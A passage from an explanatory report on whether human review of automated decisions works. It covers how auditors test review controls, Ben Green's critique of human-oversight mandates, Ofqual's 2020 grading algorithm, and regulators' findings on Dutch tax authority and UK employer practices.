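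The auditor also has to judge whether the review is precise enough. Suppose a manager reviews a quarter's invoices as a single total of $20 million and investigates only if it differs by more than 5 per cent from her forecast. She may never notice errors that add up to less than $1 million. Even if she performs this review faithfully every quarter, it can't be relied on to catch a $300,000 overpayment.

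PCAOB standards rank ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually provide, from least to most: asking staff about it, watching them perform it, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. When the control is a review, performing it again is similar to the second review of alerts by an experienced investigator, especially if the auditor doesn't see the first verdict.

Even reworking a sample of decisions can be a weak test when errors are rare. Suppose an auditor reworks 60 randomly chosen decisions from a queue in which 2 per cent are wrong. The chance that all 60 are right is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent, and in that case a reviewer who approved everything unread would pass with no exceptions. The auditor would need about 150 decisions for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong one, so adding planted errors is more efficient.

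The PCAOB's guidance applies to controls over financial reporting. It would cover the valuations in an investment firm's accounts if the auditor relied on the firm's reviews of them, but not an agency's decisions on benefit claims. A data protection regulator could adopt the same reasoning about signatures, and the Amsterdam judgment on Uber comes close to it.

### Green's objection to oversight mandates

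Green objects to the whole approach of requiring human review. The 41 policies he examined restrict solely automated decisions, require people to keep discretion over the algorithm's advice, or require human input to be meaningful. He argues that all three kinds of policy rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms well, and so create a false sense of security.

He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also have to give empirical evidence that such review works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

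One objection is that this could block improvements. Suppose an agency's clerks alone get 10 per cent of decisions wrong, and the software gets 6 per cent wrong. If the agency can't prove that reviewing the software's decisions reduces errors further, it may have to keep relying on the clerks alone. But Green asks for evidence of whatever the agency relies on, so the agency could argue openly that the software is accurate enough without review, and the public could decide whether to accept that.

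Evidence about a review process is also hard to gather before the process exists. Laboratory experiments help, but they differ from the workplace in the same ways as the heart-sound and discrimination studies. An agency could run the software on real cases for a few months without letting its output affect anyone, and have reviewers check its proposals against decisions that experienced staff had made independently. This would give a first estimate of the catch rate and the false-override rate. The agency would have to repeat the test after launch, because reviewers may become less careful as they get used to the system.

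Institutional oversight can be as symbolic as individual review. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, England's exams regulator, which used an algorithm in 2020 to standardise school grades. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, but Ofqual wanted the Society's experts to sign non-disclosure agreements. An external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Green's proposal would depend on giving outside reviewers the access and authority these groups lacked.

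The value of a hearing is a good reason to let a claimant speak to an official, but it doesn't justify an agency's claim that the official catches the software's errors. Recent rulings have made review in name only riskier, which answers part of Green's complaint. His main objection still applies to Article 22, the UK test and Article 14, because an organisation can satisfy each of them without measuring whether its reviewers catch errors.

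### What organisations could show when asked

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), asked the country's tax authority about its selection software. The answers, which AP reports in the annexes to its August letter, covered more than 100 tools in use. The tax authority reported human intervention for more than three-quarters of them and none for nearly 15 per cent, and did not know for a few. AP did not accept that the reported intervention proved meaningful review, and told the tax authority to assess whether it did.

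Other records were less complete. The tax authority had carried out a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of a system's risks to people) on the process around fewer than 10 per cent of the tools. It did not know when it introduced more than 15 per cent of them, and it had tested very few for bias. For nearly 15 per cent, nobody had recorded how staff chose the selection criteria. The regulator found that the tax authority had answered fairly carefully on the whole, so these gaps probably reflect missing records more than a careless reply. The tax authority also said it was developing further documents, which the regulator could not take into account.

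UK employers also often relied on recruitment software without effective human oversight. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* summarises this finding from a March 2026 ICO report, which drew on evidence from more than 30 employers. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes the ICO's conclusion that its evidence suggests fewer safeguards are in place than the law requires. The sample is too small to estimate a national rate, but the ICO dealt with the employers directly instead of using an anonymous questionnaire. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), a draft analysis of its new guidance, also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

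Few finance leaders in KPMG's survey said they formally track failed AI adoption, and those who do may record only abandoned projects, not the wrong decisions their reviewers approved.
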